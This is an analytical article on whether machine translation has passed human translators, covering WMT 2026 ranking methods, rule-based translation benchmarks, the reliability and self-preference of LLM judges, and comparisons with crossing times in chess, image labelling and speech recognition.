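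*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the rankings from WMT's released ratings, using two independently written programs. It covered sixteen language pairs and 44 entries, including one of the team's own. The human translation from scratch had the highest average score. The post-edited human translation came eighth, behind six participating machine systems, when the team averaged over all segments, and second when they averaged within each document first.

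Spoken material is responsible for most of this jump. Each video clip counted as one document with a single segment, while a software file could have up to 37 segments. Kanojia and colleagues compared the post-edited translation with their own machine entry on texts for which both had ratings:

| Text | Segments | Documents | Post-edited translation | Machine entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken | 309 | 309 | 83.4 | 63.9 |
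| Everything else, by segment | 1,161 | – | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| Everything else, by document | – | 178 | 79.1 | 78.1 |
| All, by segment | 1,470 | – | 80.5 | 74.7 |
| All, by document | – | 487 | 81.8 | 69.1 |

Spoken clips make up 21% of these segments but 63% of the documents. The post-edited translation did better on them than on other texts, so averaging by document raised its score by 1.3 points. The machine entry did much worse on them, and its score fell by 5.6 points. Stronger machines also scored lower on documents with video or screenshots. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, averaged 74.7 on them and 88.6 on plain text. The post-edited translation therefore gained six places mainly because the machines' averages fell.

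Neither average is clearly the right one. Averaging by segment gives a long software file dozens of times the weight of a video clip, and averaging by document gives that clip as much weight as a whole news article. In 2025 the organisers tried to keep any one type of text from dominating a segment average by giving each type about 9,000 words and between 60 and 100 segments where they could. Averaging by document would have undone this, because 62 of the 113 English documents were spoken clips. In the 2024 English–Russian test, 111 of the 170 documents were spoken clips, according to *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, so the earlier rankings might also look different with the other average.

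### Was the human translation really ahead in 2026?

The translation from scratch ranked first, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Only six of the sixteen language pairs had human entries, whereas many of the machines also had to translate into languages such as Kazakh and Belarusian. Even within a pair, raters scored different passages for different entries. Kanojia and colleagues therefore call an entry's rank descriptive only.

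Their own machine entry allows a rough correction for passage difficulty, because it shares many rated passages with each human translation. On 1,363 shared segments, the translation from scratch scored 83.7 and the machine entry 78.0, a gap of 5.7 points. On 1,470 shared segments, the post-edited translation scored 80.5 and the machine entry 74.7, a gap of 5.8 points. The two human translations beat the machine by almost the same margin, so the post-edited translation seems to have had harder passages, which may explain most of the distance between first place and eighth.

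The same machine entry also allows an indirect comparison between the human translations and the strongest machines. Kanojia and colleagues report how far it was from the average of six leading systems in each language pair. Across the six pairs with human entries, the gap averages about 5.3 points, weighted by the number of segments. The humans were therefore about half a point above the average of the leading machines, which is too little to count as a lead in such a rough comparison.

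When scores are averaged by document, the machine entry was about 8.8 points behind the leading machines, 11.3 behind the translation from scratch and 12.7 behind the post-edited one, which puts the human entries roughly 2.5 to 4 points ahead of those machines. This calculation assumes that the human entries had a similar mix of languages and passages, so a difference of a point or two could easily disappear. The results suggest that people were close to the best machines when scored by segment and somewhat ahead when scored by document.

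Kanojia and colleagues also counted highlighted errors. The translation from scratch had 1.22 per segment, of which 0.30 were major. The post-edited translation had fewer errors, 0.81 per segment, but slightly more major ones, 0.36. If a major error counts as five minor ones, post-editing does better, with a penalty of 2.25 against 2.42 for translation from scratch. If it counts as ten, translation from scratch does better, with 3.92 against 4.05. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an LLM judge favored post-editing much more strongly, giving it an average place of 1.3 against 13.3 for translation from scratch.

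The two human entries also measure different things. A translation from scratch shows how well people translate alone, while a post-edited one shows whether people can still improve a machine's work, and part of its quality comes from the machine. If post-editing came first and the best machine second, one could fairly say that machine translation had passed unaided translators but still benefited from human editing.

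### Why the human reference rose and fell

Part of the apparent comeback in 2026 comes from a change of measure. The 2025 figure of six out of fifteen counts language pairs, while the first place in 2026 is based on an average over all of an entry's ratings. A human entry could be outside the winning cluster in most pairs and still have the highest average if it won the rest by a wide margin. Both results could therefore occur even if neither the translators nor the machines had changed.

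Human references also vary in quality. The organisers knew in 2024 that their English–Hindi reference was poor, and the two German references that year ranked three places apart. Tom Kocmi, one of WMT's organisers, said in a podcast by the translation news outlet Slator that WMT's translators had to cope with fatigue and time pressure and were not allowed to post-edit. He considers claims of human parity unreliable.

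A weak translator could explain an isolated result, such as twelfth place for the Chinese–English reference in 2023. It is a less likely explanation for nine losses in fifteen pairs, since WMT would have had to get weak translators for most of them by chance. However, poor working conditions could affect all the pairs at once. A machine that beats tired translators has beaten a real human baseline, but perhaps not the one most people mean by "professional translator".

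The texts also became harder in 2025. For news, speech and social media, the organisers used a program that predicts from the source text alone how well it will be translated, and kept the documents with the worst predictions. For speech, this removed 90% of the clips, and people then checked the rest by hand. Because the organisers wanted texts that would challenge machines, the selection should have favoured human translators. The human reference still did poorly in 2025, which makes the machines' results more impressive, unless the texts were just as hard for translators.

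Speech could help human translators in a different way. In 2025, participants received the videos and automatic transcripts, which contained errors. For the Czech texts, the human translators first corrected the transcripts by watching the videos. A machine that relied on a faulty transcript could translate it perfectly and still get the speaker's meaning wrong.

In 2026 the machine entry by Kanojia and colleagues was 14.3 points behind the human translation from scratch on spoken texts and only 3.6 points behind on the rest. The entry was a selection from the output of several models, and its spoken translations were often poor. Over all sixteen language pairs, it was also about 14 points behind the six leading machines on speech. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the translation from scratch had a particular advantage in speech over the best machines. The post-edited translation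 may have had one, since it was 19.5 points ahead of the same entry.

The new way of rating could also have changed the ranking. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* that annotators agreed more when they saw two translations side by side than when they rated one at a time with MQM. Better agreement makes it easier to separate entries of similar quality, but it doesn't by itself favour people or machines. An annotator who sees two versions may notice that one lacks a sentence, which either a translator or a machine could have left out. Rating the 2025 translations again side by side would show whether the method changes the ranking.

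Finally, seven of the language pairs on WMT's 2025 list were new, including English to Maasai and English to Bhojpuri. Machines have much less text to learn from in these languages, so people should do relatively well. If so, the new pairs improved the human reference's overall result, and it did even worse than six out of fifteen on the older pairs. But experienced translators may also be harder to find for small languages, which would make the human reference weaker on the new pairs.

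Four of the six pairs with human entries in 2026 were also on the 2025 list: Czech–German and English into Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese. Comparing only these four would remove the effect of changing languages, but the texts and the rating method would still differ. WMT changes several things every year because a test that stayed the same would become too easy and might end up in the machines' training data. These changes make it hard to tell whether a shift in the human reference's rank is due to the machines.

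### Tests without a human translation

Ten of the sixteen language pairs that Kanojia and colleagues studied had no human reference translation in 2026. They point out that human translations are slow and expensive to produce, especially as a test expands to more languages. WMT can still rank the machines in these pairs because its raters judge each translation against the source text.

Some automatic metrics need a reference translation, so Kanojia and colleagues built substitutes called pseudo-references. They had seven models translate 3,277 documents, using up to five prompts per model, for 26 combinations in total. Three programs estimated the quality of every translation without a reference, and another program used their scores to choose one translation for each document. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then corrected some of the weaker choices.

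An early version of this procedure sometimes selected translations in the wrong language, an error a human translator would not make. A checking program flagged the selected translations of 154 documents, though nine of these were false alarms in which it misidentified Indonesian as Malay. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 54 were in another language, nearly always Russian. The scoring programs had given fluent text high scores regardless of its language. After the researchers added a penalty for this error, the number of wrong-language translations fell to zero.

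The final pseudo-references worked about as well as human translations for ranking machines. On the 1,363 segments that also had a human translation from scratch, Kanojia and colleagues ranked 30 systems by their similarity to each kind of reference and compared both rankings with the human raters' ranking. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.83 with the pseudo-references and 0.82 with the human translations.

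An organiser who only wants to know which machine is best therefore has little reason to pay for a human translation. The human entry is mostly a by-product of a contest between machines, and it can disappear just when people want to know whether machines have passed it. The Swedish chess association had a similar difficulty when it could no longer arrange enough games between strong programs and people. But researchers could still roughly compare the rating of a program without human opponents with Kasparov's. ESA scores are not comparable across language pairs, so a translator's score in German can't replace a missing one in Kazakh. The entry by Kanojia and colleagues averaged 78.4 points from English into Kazakh, and nobody can tell from the 2026 test whether a Kazakh translator would have scored higher.

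## Can the same translation be above and below the human level at once?

WMT uses new texts and new translators every year, so when the human reference moves up or down the ranking, it is hard to say why. The Last Translation Benchmark (Zouhar, Bafna et al., September 2026) allows a cleaner comparison. It uses one set of texts, with one human translation of each, and scores the human and machine translations in several ways. The human translations were far ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by one method and behind it by others.

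### How a contributor writes an example

A contributor picks a text that translation programs are likely to get wrong and writes a good translation of it. The benchmark's website then shows translations of the same text by up to ten programs. After reviewing their mistakes, the contributor writes one or more rules that every good translation should satisfy. A language model marks each translation "pass" or "fail" on each rule, and a translation succeeds only if it passes every rule.

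In one example, the task is to translate "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" into Czech. The usual Czech word for a nurse, *sestra*, also means "sister" and is feminine. These nurses are men, so the rule forbids *sestra* and similar words. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol all used *sestra*. The contributor wrote *zdravotníci*, a masculine word for health workers, which passes. It is vaguer than "nurses", but the rule doesn't cover vagueness.

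The website accepts an example only if the contributor's own translation passes and no more than two of the ten programs do. A second contributor who knows both languages then checks that the mistake matters and that an expert translator could have avoided it. The first version of the benchmark has 3,456 examples in 109 languages, with an average of 1.8 rules each.

### One set of translations, five scores

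Zouhar and colleagues compared the translations on 911 of the examples, all of them text. The first row of the table gives the percentage of texts on which a translation passed every rule, and the other rows give average scores out of 100:

| Scoring method | Human | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, with Qwen 3.7 Plus as the checker | 99.8 | 41.9 |
| Overall score from Qwen 3.7 Plus | 81.7 | 87.2 |
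| Comet QE 22, an automatic metric | 60.3 | 64.6 |
| Bilingual raters, before they saw the rules | 81.4 | 77.0 |
| The same raters, after they saw the rules | 90.8 | 68.1 |

Qwen 3.7 Plus, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, produced the first two rows. When it checked the rules, the human translations were 58 points ahead. When it acted as a general LLM judge, with only a description of what good and bad translations are like, they were 5.5 points behind. All six models tested in both roles put the human translations ahead as rule checkers and Gemini's ahead as general judges.

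An Italian example suggests how this can happen. Most programs translated "Come si dice formaggio in inglese?" as "How do you say cheese in English?" Every word is correct and the English is natural, but the question now contains its own answer. The rule requires *formaggio* to stay in Italian. A judge without the rule has to notice the problem, and Zouhar and colleagues argue that a model acting as judge may miss it for the same reason the translating model did.

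Showing the rules to the translating models raised their average pass rate from 7.2% to 89.8%, so the models could usually write an acceptable translation once they knew what to look out for. When they had to write their own rules before translating, the rate reached only 12.9%.

Comet QE 22 predicts the score a person would give a translation, using the source text but no human reference. On this metric the human translations came last of 30 entries, and Google Translate came second, although it followed the rules on fewer than 2% of the texts. A similar metric, MetricX QE 24, gave the machine translations slightly lower scores when the models had seen the rules (79.7 instead of 81.7), even though far more of the translations then followed them. Perhaps a translator often has to depart from the source's wording to avoid these mistakes, and the metrics lower the score for it. Metrics that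 use a reference can't fairly compare the human translation with the others, because it is the reference. It scores a perfect 100 on ChrF, for example, which counts shared strings of letters.

The 22 bilingual raters, who worked on a sample of 317 texts, preferred the human translations from the start, but only by 4.4 points. If the difference between the two scores for a text had a standard deviation of 35 points, the margin of error on the average difference would be about ±3.9 points, nearly as large as the gap. After the raters saw the rules, the gap grew to 22.7 points.

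Some raters had probably overlooked mistakes. They may also have disagreed with the contributors about which mistakes matter, as Zouhar and colleagues suggest. In a Korean example, an apple seller politely addresses an elderly customer as "grandmother", and most programs translated this as "Grandma". Under the rule, a translation fails if it suggests that the two are related. One rater might find "Grandma" seriously misleading, while another might think most readers would understand it from the context.

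### A test made of machine failures

The rule scores don't measure how well people or machines normally translate. The website accepted an example only if most of the programs failed on it and it had a human translation that passed. Suppose a translator and a machine are equally good, and each makes a serious mistake in 100 of 1,000 texts, independently of the other. Only the machine will fail on about 90 texts, and only the translator will fail on about 90 others. A benchmark that kept only the first group would give the translator 100% and the machine 0%.

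The real filter is a little looser, since up to two programs may pass, which is how Gemini could reach 41.9%. But Zouhar and colleagues then chose the 911 texts partly because they were the hardest, which tilted the selection further against the programs. The person who wrote each human translation also wrote the rules for it. A translator who didn't know the rules might well make some of the same mistakes as the programs, and that translator's pass rate would be a better human baseline than 99.8%. The rules also cover only particular mistakes, so a translation can pass and still be clumsy everywhere else. The researchers call the benchmark a stress test and say it does not estimate typical quality.

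It is still informative about machines. Nineteen of the 29 systems in the comparison had never appeared on the website, so contributors could not have written examples specifically to defeat them. The best of those nineteen, GPT-5.6 Luna, passed the rules on 19.3% of the texts. The difficulties are therefore common to many current models.

The other rows also come from texts chosen to make machines fail. The raters preferred the human translations by 4.4 points on these texts, but a machine could easily be ahead on ordinary ones. The general judges preferred Gemini even on the texts chosen to make machines fail, which is more reason to doubt the judges than the human translators.

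### Ahead on accuracy, behind on fluency

The ranking of human and machine translations can also change on ordinary texts. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, thirteen professional linguists rated English-to-Russian translations of 497 passages from WMT's 2024 test, which included news, fiction, social media and speech. They compared the human reference with the seven best machine systems, scoring accuracy and fluency separately. They spent a median of more than six minutes on each translation, while WMT's own annotators had taken 34 seconds.

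| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 80.81 | 87.08 | 83.94 |
| Dubformer | 83.65 | 84.08 | 83.87 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.39 | 78.80 | 80.60 |

Dubformer, a system from an AI dubbing company, was nearly 3 points more accurate than the human and 3 points less fluent. Claude 3.5 was also more accurate than the human, but much less fluent. The other five machines were behind the human on both scales, so machines in general had not passed the human on accuracy. The systems date from 2024, and the study covers one language pair and one human translation. Microsoft's 2018 system had also come closer to professional translators on accuracy than on fluency.

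The researchers also scored the same passages in other ways. They had WMT's original ratings and a set from their own in-house annotators, who spoke both languages well but didn't need a translation background. For each group of raters, they ranked the eight translations by the average score and by MQM's weighted count of errors. The human reference came in these places:

| Raters | By score out of 100 | By weighted errors |
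|---|---|---|
| WMT's annotators | 3rd | 1st |
| In-house annotators | 3rd | 4th |
| Professional linguists | 1st | 3rd |

Some of these differences are small, and WMT's scores on these passages showed no statistically significant differences among the top seven entries. But the same linguists ranked the human reference first when accuracy and fluency counted equally, and third when they counted errors. They had rated errors of meaning as more severe, on average, than errors of grammar, style or fluency. A formula that weights major errors five times as heavily as minor ones therefore favours accurate translations over fluent ones, even without an explicit term for accuracy.

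### How much should accuracy count?

Suppose a machine translation scores 90 for accuracy and 80 for fluency, and a human translation scores 86 and 88. If accuracy has a weight of *w* and fluency has the rest, the machine leads when

90*w* + 80(1 − *w*) > 86*w* + 88(1 − *w*).

This simplifies to 4*w* > 8(1 − *w*), so the machine leads only if accuracy has more than two-thirds of the weight. With equal weights, the human leads 87 to 85. If accuracy has three-quarters of the weight, the machine leads 87.5 to 86.5. A law firm might reasonably choose the higher accuracy weight for a contract, and an advertising agency might choose the lower one for a slogan.

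The same calculation shows that the Russian result is sensitive to the weight given to accuracy. Dubformer leads the human reference if accuracy has more than 51.4% of the weight, while Claude 3.5 leads it only above about 84%. Two people could therefore agree with every score the linguists gave and still disagree about whether Dubformer had passed the human, because they weight accuracy differently.

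The result of weighting accuracy and fluency equally depends on how raters use the two scales, so equal weights are not neutral. Suppose raters saw the same difference in fluency but spread their scores more widely, so that the human led by 16 points instead of 8. Accuracy would then need more than 80% of the weight for the machine to score higher overall, even though the translations were the same.

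If a machine is better on both accuracy and fluency, it ranks higher whatever the weights are. In the invented case, a machine that scored 90 and 89 would beat the human this way. At 90 and 80, neither translation is better on both scales, so ranking them requires choosing a weight. Even a lead on both scales could disappear if someone added a third scale, such as style.

This also limits the crossing date. Suppose the machine in the example gains a steady two points a year on each scale, while the human scores stay the same. It passed the human on accuracy two years ago and will do so on fluency in four years. With equal weights, the crossing date is one year from now. Other weights can move it anywhere within that six-year period, but not outside it.

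Evaluators could avoid the choice by scoring accuracy and naturalness separately. Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, prove mathematically that accuracy trades off against naturalness, and argue that no single score can fully describe a system. They recommend plotting each system's accuracy against its naturalness. A weak system can still improve on both. They note that when developers tune a system for an accuracy metric such as BLEU, its output at first becomes more natural too, and turns less natural only if they tune it too far.

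A plot would show a buyer of translations what each system is good at, but it would give a date when machines surpassed humans at translation as a whole only once the machine was ahead on both axes.

### Who can judge the best translations?

All of this assumes someone can measure accuracy and fluency reliably, which becomes harder as translations improve. Zouhar and colleagues quote a passage from WMT's 2026 test, apparently about a racehorse, in which "he" was "travelling beautifully". Google Translate chose a Czech verb for going on a journey, and the human translator chose one for galloping. A human rater gave Google's version 70 out of 100 and the human translator's 90, but an automatic metric scored Google's higher, at 86.0 to 84.4.

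Such disagreements are common. Kanojia and colleagues compared three metrics that don't use a reference translation with the human ratings from WMT's 2025 test. For two translations of the same passage, the metrics gave a higher score to the one that people had rated higher only 56% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Averaging a metric's scores over many passages partly cancels out random mistakes, but not systematic ones. Kanojia and colleagues also ranked whole systems, and averaging didn't remove much of the disagreement between the metrics and the human raters. Their correlations imply that the best of the three metrics put about 65% of pairs of systems in the same order as the raters did, and the worst put 56%.

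Human raters also disagree with one another, which limits how well any metric can match them. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) used WMT tests in which several groups of people had rated the same translations. It treated one group's ratings as correct and measured how closely the other groups and the automatic metrics matched them. The first group used MQM, and other groups that also used it agreed with its ranking of translations of the same passage in only 47% to 61% of comparisons. These figures count ties, so they are not directly comparable with the 56% to 58% above.

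Several metrics did as well as the human groups or better. For English to German in 2023, the best metric agreed with the chosen group in 62.5% of comparisons, while the best human group agreed with it in 58.4%. Proietti and colleagues think it is premature to claim human parity in judging translations, even though these results would meet the usual standard for it. The measure may favour metrics because they give finely graded scores, whereas people tend to use a few round values. Some of the human ratings may also have been careless. And a metric can score well by learning the habits of the people whose ratings count as correct, much as a speech recogniser can learn the habits of whoever wrote the reference transcript.

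They also found that a metric that assesses only fluency did as well as a group of human raters on one test. Someone who reads only the translation can't tell whether a fluent sentence matches the meaning of the original. If fluency alone is enough to predict the ratings, the translations in the test probably differed mainly in fluency. In that case, the result is weak evidence about whether metrics can find serious errors of meaning.

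LLM judges have a mixed record. In *FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three people compared pairs of translations into Chinese for accuracy, fluency and style. The best method asked the model DeepSeek-R1 about each quality separately and combined the answers. It chose the same overall winner as most of the annotators for 65% of the pairs from English and 70% of those from Russian, excluding pairs that people had called a tie. Models did worse on close calls. On the accuracy of translations from English, seven models agreed with the human majority an average of 58% of the time when the three people were unanimous, and 43% when one dissented. The models could also declare a tie, so 43% isn't necessarily worse than guessing.

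Swapping the order of the two translations changed about a third of the models' answers on each quality. DeepSeek-R1's combined verdicts still agreed with people about equally often in either order. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may change their answers less often.

Asking only about meaning gives better results. *M-GATE* (2026) has a model translate an English sentence into another language and back. Three small LLM judges then compare the two English sentences and rate how much of the meaning survived. On 300 sentences, their average rating correlated at 0.78 with the average rating of three professional annotators, and the judges agreed with one another more than the professionals did. But the judges don't receive the text in the other language, so they can't rate how well it reads.

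### Judges that favour their own work

An LLM judge may also prefer its own translations. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write a test and then score all three models' translations. The source languages, among them Bemba and Aymara, have little text for models to learn from. Each model ranked itself first. Claude's average rank was 1.12 on its own test, but it came last on Gemini's (1.56) and GPT-4.1's (1.78).

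Part of this bias comes from the texts, because sentences a model wrote are easier for it to translate. The rest comes from the scoring. Xu and colleagues found the bias hard to measure in major languages because all three models got nearly perfect scores there. Gao and colleagues also found that, in translations into Chinese, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 favoured the output of their own model series more than people did.

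Specific rules reduce models' bias toward their own translations. Zouhar and colleagues measured how much higher a model ranked its own translations than other models ranked them, as a share of the number of models. For Gemma 4, an open model from Google, the figure was 27.6% when it gave general scores and 8.9% when it checked rules. Four of the five other models also had less bias with rules, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked its own translations lower than other models did with both methods. Qwen 3.7 Plus gave its own translations an average of 91.6 out of 100, its highest score for any entry, but only 12.6% of them passed when it checked them against the rules.

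Rules don't always remove the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) examines HealthBench, a test of medical answers in which judges check each answer against written criteria. One Gemma model overestimated its own score by nearly 11 points. The bias was comparatively low for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. In the same way, a rule that forbids the word *sestra* is easier to verify than one that asks for a creative pun.

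Self-preference in the narrow sense can't explain why the general judges placed Gemini above the human translators, because judges from Alibaba and OpenAI also ranked it higher. The judges may have missed the mistakes, or they may like the way machines write. The experiment in which models saw the rules before translating helps to separate these explanations. About 90% of those machine translations passed, and general judges gave them an average of 86.0. Nearly all the human translations passed too, but they averaged only about 77 across the six judges. That gap would be explained by a liking for machine wording, or by small slips elsewhere in the human translations, since the contributors did not have to be professional translators.

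## Does an unclear crossing date mean that progress was slow?

An unclear crossing date does not by itself mean that progress was slow, because how long people argue about the date depends on how they measure the work as well as on how fast the machines improve. People have argued since 2018 about whether machines translate as well as professionals, but this doesn't show that machine translation improved slowly. At Go, machines took decades to get from beginner to champion level, yet the two dates proposed for when they reached champion level are only fourteen months apart. Some people still dispute that machines match trained humans at labelling photographs, although the machines took only about three years to get there from the level of an untrained person, if they did.

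### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts has estimated crossing times for five tasks. The table includes dates from its separate studies, such as *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020).

| Task | Entered the human range | Left it | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
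| StarCraft, up to high professional level | – | – | about 20 |
| ImageNet photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

On ImageNet, the best program of 2010 had an error rate of 28.2%. The 2012 winner had an error rate of 15.3%, better than the 19% median for the five untrained people AI Impacts tested. In 2015 a program reached 4.5%, just below the 5.1% of the practised annotator who served as the high human baseline.

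The short crossing time for image labelling partly reflects how AI Impacts chose the two ends of the range. The ImageNet annotator had practised on a few hundred pictures, while a chess champion has practised for most of a lifetime. AI Impacts quotes ratings of 800 for a chess beginner and 1500 for an average player. At the average pace of 43 points a year, machines would have needed about sixteen years to get from beginner to average. So image labelling still looks faster than chess, but by less than the table suggests.

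The end date of the ImageNet crossing is also open to dispute. *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition* describes a later study that allowed several correct labels per picture and separated living things from objects. On one part of that test, the median person got 99% right and the best program 95%. People had lost marks on the original test for not knowing the names of dog breeds.

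Before that crossing was complete, Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, argued that machines usually take decades to cross the human range. Chess had taken about four decades and backgammon about two, and most of the quick exceptions were easy or narrow problems such as arithmetic. Grace thought that machine translation was also crossing the range gradually, but gave no dates and noted that translation was harder to measure. Nobody seems to have measured when machines first matched a beginning translator, so the start of the crossing in translation is as uncertain as the end.

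### A rule of thumb for the doubt

Suppose a machine's score rises by *r* points a year, and two researchers choose human baselines that differ by *s* points. The machine will pass the higher baseline *s*/*r* years after the lower one. This gives a rule of thumb:

doubt about the date ≈ spread of defensible baselines ÷ improvement per year.

Slow progress therefore makes the crossing date less clear, but so does a wide spread of baselines. The formula counts only progress near the human level, so it doesn't measure how long the machine took to reach that level.

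For the Switchboard telephone recordings, the two main human baselines were error rates of 5.9% and 5.1%. Microsoft's system improved from 5.8% in October 2016 to 5.1% in August 2017, or 0.84 points a year. At that rate, the rule gives an uncertainty of about eleven months in the crossing date. The actual difference between the two crossing dates was ten months, because the 2016 system was already slightly better than the easier baseline.

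The crossing date is much less certain if the older human figure of 4% is the baseline. According to Faria and colleagues, the best published result was still 4.3% in June 2022, although at Microsoft's pace a machine would have passed 4% around the end of 2018. Machines had cut their error rate by 0.7 points in ten months, and then by only another 0.8 in almost five years. If any baseline from 5.9% to 4% is acceptable, the crossing could fall anywhere between October 2016 and an unknown date after June 2022.

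On the CallHome recordings of friends and relatives, the human baselines were error rates of 11.3% and 6.8%, 4.5 points apart. Across both sets of recordings, the best system's error rate was 25.4% in 2000 and Microsoft's averaged about 8.4% in 2016, a fall of roughly one point a year. At that rate, the choice of baseline moves the crossing date by more than four years. If errors instead fell by a constant proportion each year, it moves the date by about seven years, so the straight-line estimate is only safe when the baselines are close together.

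For chess, the choice of human hardly affects the crossing date. The human rating record was 2851 in 2006, held by Garry Kasparov, and 2882 in 2020, only 31 points higher. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts the top program on the Swedish rating list at 1631 in 1984. Rybka had 2902 in 2006, an average gain of 58 points a year. At that rate, programs would gain 31 points in about half a year.

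Most of the nine years between chess's usual dates, 1997 and 2006, come from a difference in hardware. Deep Blue ran on a machine that IBM built for chess, while the Swedish ratings covered programs on standard hardware. AI Impacts treats those ratings as rising in a straight line and found no jump worth ten or more years of progress between 1984 and 2018. On a straight line between the 1984 and 2006 figures, the best program on the list in 1997 would have had about 2380 points, some 470 below Kasparov's record. At 58 points a year, programs on standard hardware would have needed about eight years to close that gap.

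The rule is hard to apply to translation because the yearly tests change too much to give a rate of improvement. Microsoft's 2018 experiment allows one rough estimate, since the same workers rated old and new systems on the same sentences. The best system of 2017 scored 62.3 and Microsoft's scored 69.0, a gain of 6.7 points in about a year. On articles originally written in Chinese, Microsoft's system was 2.8 points behind professional translators. If that pace had continued, it would have caught up on this measure in about five months, so Microsoft's claim was wrong for those articles but may have been only months early.

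That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the ratings covered only accuracy and half of the test favoured machines. Professional raters who read whole articles set a higher standard, and a human translation still came first in several language pairs in 2022 and 2023. But the jump from 62.3 to 69.0 is good evidence that machine translation was improving quickly in the year the argument about the date began.

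### Why the argument about chess ended

Chess programs kept improving after they passed the champion, and chess ratings have no known upper limit. The top rating on the Swedish list rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in July 2020, about 47 points a year. In 2006, a 150-point uncertainty about how the computer and human scales line up was serious, but by about 2009 the programs' lead over the human record was larger than that.

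The rule of thumb therefore also gives a rough estimate of how long an argument about baselines will last. If the lowest and highest defensible baselines are 150 points apart and the machine gains 50 points a year, it will pass the highest three years after it passes the lowest.

By 2020 the program's lead was 676 points, which gives it an expected score of 98% against the best human rating ever recorded. If 150 points of that lead came from a scale error, the expected score would still be 95%. If each doubling of computer speed added 70 points, as the Swedish association once found, the program would still match the human record on a computer about 800 times slower.

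In English draughts, better play improves results only up to a point. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of pancreatic cancer. Chinook became champion, but it never won a match against Tinsley, and a better program might not have won one either. Researchers proved in 2007 that both sides can force a draw from the starting position, so even a perfect program will only draw with a person who makes no mistakes.

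The 2007 proof also limited the argument, because nobody could be better at avoiding defeat than a program that knew how to guarantee at least a draw. Someone could still be better at setting traps for weaker players, and AI Impacts notes that programs could improve further against imperfect opponents.

### When the reference hides the lead

When a test compares transcripts with a human reference, mistakes in the reference limit how well an accurate transcript can score. If 3% of the reference's words are wrong, a perfect transcript will have a measured error rate of about 3%, because it differs from the reference at each of those words. If the human baseline is 5.1%, accuracy alone can give a machine a lead of at most about 2.1 points.

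Errors in the reference transcript can even make a perfect machine score worse than a person. Suppose a human transcriber gets 2% of the words wrong, and three-quarters of her mistakes also appear in the reference because the person who wrote it misheard the same sounds. The scoring program counts these shared mistakes as correct. It counts her other mistakes, 0.5% of the words, as errors, along with another 1.5% that she got right and the reference got wrong. Her measured error rate is 2%, while the perfect machine's is 3% because it is marked wrong wherever the reference is wrong.

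*TamilEOT* (2026) estimates a ceiling of this kind for a test in which programs decide whether a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn. Two sources of labels agreed on 62.3% of the test, and about 99.3% of those labels were right. About 93.5% of the remaining labels were right. The weighted average is 97.1%, so a program that scored much higher would be matching incorrect labels.

That ceiling is uncertain because the estimate rests on 197 clips that one person checked, and three of that person's own labels were wrong. The uncertainty does not matter much yet, since the best program scored 86.13%, about eleven points below the ceiling. A faulty reference mainly causes problems near the top of the scale, which is also where researchers compare machines with skilled people.

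The original Switchboard test made a considerable lead over human transcribers look small. With the original reference, IBM's later research system was 0.8 points ahead of IBM's best human transcriber. With Faria and colleagues' corrected references and scoring rules, it was two points ahead of the best commercial human transcript. The two comparisons involved different people, so we can't attribute the whole change to the corrections. Still, some of the apparent slowdown between 2017 and 2022 probably came from the original reference.

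Using several human references reduces the penalty for harmless differences in style. But *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts* (2024) acknowledges that its method can also mask human mistakes, because a transcript may match whichever reference is closest. If one reference contains a wrong word, a machine can make the same error without penalty.

### The same progress on two graphs

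A measure can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a machine gets each word of a transcript right with probability *p*, independently of the others. A sentence of *L* words is then flawless with probability *p*<sup>*L*</sup>:

| Words right | Flawless 20-word sentences | Flawless 100-word passages |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 29% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
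| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Raising the share of correct words from 94% to 95% increases the share of flawless sentences by 7 percentage points, while going from 98% to 99% increases it by 15. On the graph of 100-word passages, the machine seems to achieve almost nothing until 95% of words are correct, and then it improves very fast. A court that needs flawless passages would see progress this way, but a person searching a transcript for a name would have found the machine useful long before.

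Scoring sentences instead of words doesn't change the crossing date in this simple case. If a human gets 99% of the words right, the machine catches up on all three measures when it also gets 99% of the words right.

When errors cluster, the crossing date can depend on whether we count wrong words or flawless sentences. For example, suppose a human and a machine each transcribe 100 sentences of twenty words. The human makes 100 errors spread at random, which leaves about 36 sentences flawless. The machine makes 120 errors, six in each of twenty noisy sentences, which leaves 80 flawless. The machine still gets more words wrong than the human, even though it produces more than twice as many flawless sentences.

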